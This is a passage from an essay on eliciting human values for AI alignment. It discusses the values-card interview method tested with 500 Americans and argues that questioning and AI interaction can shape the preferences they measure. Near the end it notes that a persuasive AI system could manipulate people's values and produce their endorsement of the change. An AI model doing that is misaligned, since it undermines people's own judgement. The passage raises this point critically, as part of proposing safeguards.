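The second stage can leave gaps. In the paper's example, someone must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They might prefer neither option without being indifferent between them. If they were indifferent, adding $10 to either option should make them prefer it, but it probably wouldn't. A utility function can't represent such a gap because it assigns each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

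The second stage could also explain preference reversals, but an elicitor would have to find out how a person combines the evaluations in each context. The paper accepts that people can act from habit without going through these stages, but argues that we can still make sense of the habit in terms of their values. If the heuristics view is right, such explanations may attribute to people reasons that played no part in what they did.

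### Asking what people pay attention to

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) developed a way to ask people about the considerations behind their choices. They define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that matter to them beyond the choice. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may look for one where they can talk intimately, which counts as a value, unlike the need for the restaurant to be open.

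In their method, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 asks what a person pays attention to when making a certain kind of choice. If the person answers with a slogan, it can ask what good thing the slogan protects, or about a time when they acted on it. The chatbot then summarises the answers on a "values card", which the person can edit. This could suit the comparer in the apartment example, who might be able to say what she looks for.

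To combine different people's values, the method uses short stories about characters who move from one value to another. Participants say whether each character became wiser. If most say yes, the method records a link from the first value to the second. PageRank, an algorithm originally designed to rank web pages, then finds the values with the most support. It also counts indirect support, so if people judge B wiser than A and C wiser than B, C gains from both judgements.

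Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 people representative of Americans by age, sex and political affiliation. Participants considered how a chatbot should answer one of three questions. A Christian girl asked whether to have an abortion, a parent asked how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, and the third question was about the weapons rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Half the participants finished within 15 minutes. The result was a network of 85 values and 100 links.

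About 97 per cent of participants produced a values card, 89.1 per cent felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought the final network was fair. Participants choosing values that would be wise to apply to their own question endorsed cards written for other questions as often as those written for their own, about 38 per cent of the time, which suggests that the cards weren't tied to one situation. In the abortion case, a value from a woman who had considered having an abortion rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly when ranked by direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as some evidence that the method can find expertise, though it is only one example.

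These results show that most people accepted the process, but not that the cards describe what people attend to outside the interview or predict what they will do. The cards may also make agreement look easier than it is. Two people might both want to respect the girl's freedom to choose and help her learn from someone older, but still disagree about what to tell her.

### Questions that change the answer

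A guided interview may create some of the values it reports. In this trial, GPT-4 asked the questions, drafted the cards and wrote the stories. The researchers designed the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants who agreed that a character had become wiser may have been responding to how the story was told. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that bias in the language model could affect the results.

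In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that eliciting preferences always affects how they form. For example, people favour a medical treatment more if they hear how many patients survive than if they hear how many die, even when the two figures are equivalent. People also often come to value an option more after choosing it and less after rejecting it, especially if their original preference was weak. A long series of comparisons may therefore create part of the ranking it is meant to measure.

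AI systems can have a larger effect because they interact with people repeatedly. Kanwal and Tran note that YouTube's recommendations can turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan in a weekend. If designers judged the system only by how much people enjoyed its recommendations, they would count this as a success without asking whether the listener wanted to change.

Kanwal and Tran therefore want designers to consider how an AI system affects people's wants, goals, identities and values over time. They propose that these should stay coherent and that people should endorse the changes on reflection. They also want the changes to rest on sound beliefs, stay within limits that prevent manipulation, and leave people with more power to act when the future is uncertain. These conditions can conflict, since someone who leaves a sheltered community may hold better-informed but less coherent values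 for years. A persuasive system could also produce the endorsement that seems to justify its influence.

Klingefjord and colleagues' method already includes some safeguards. Anyone can trace a winning value back to what participants said, and the network makes no recommendation between two values when people can't agree which is wiser, as happened about 4 per cent of the time. Participants can also edit their own cards. This helps them correct a card that misrepresents them, but it protects them less against suggestion, because someone the chatbot has persuaded to adopt a value will see nothing to correct.

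For a stronger check, researchers could follow Bernheim and Rangel's approach by interviewing each person several times with different chatbots and wordings, and keeping only the considerations that came up every time. They could also show some participants a story in which the character moves in the opposite direction. If most of those participants also thought the character had become wiser, the votes would reflect the storytelling more than the values. Researchers could also repeat the interview months later, as Berns and colleagues did with sacred values, to see which answers last. If someone has few settled views, very few of their answers might pass these checks, and an AI system acting for them would have to ask again when a decision arose.
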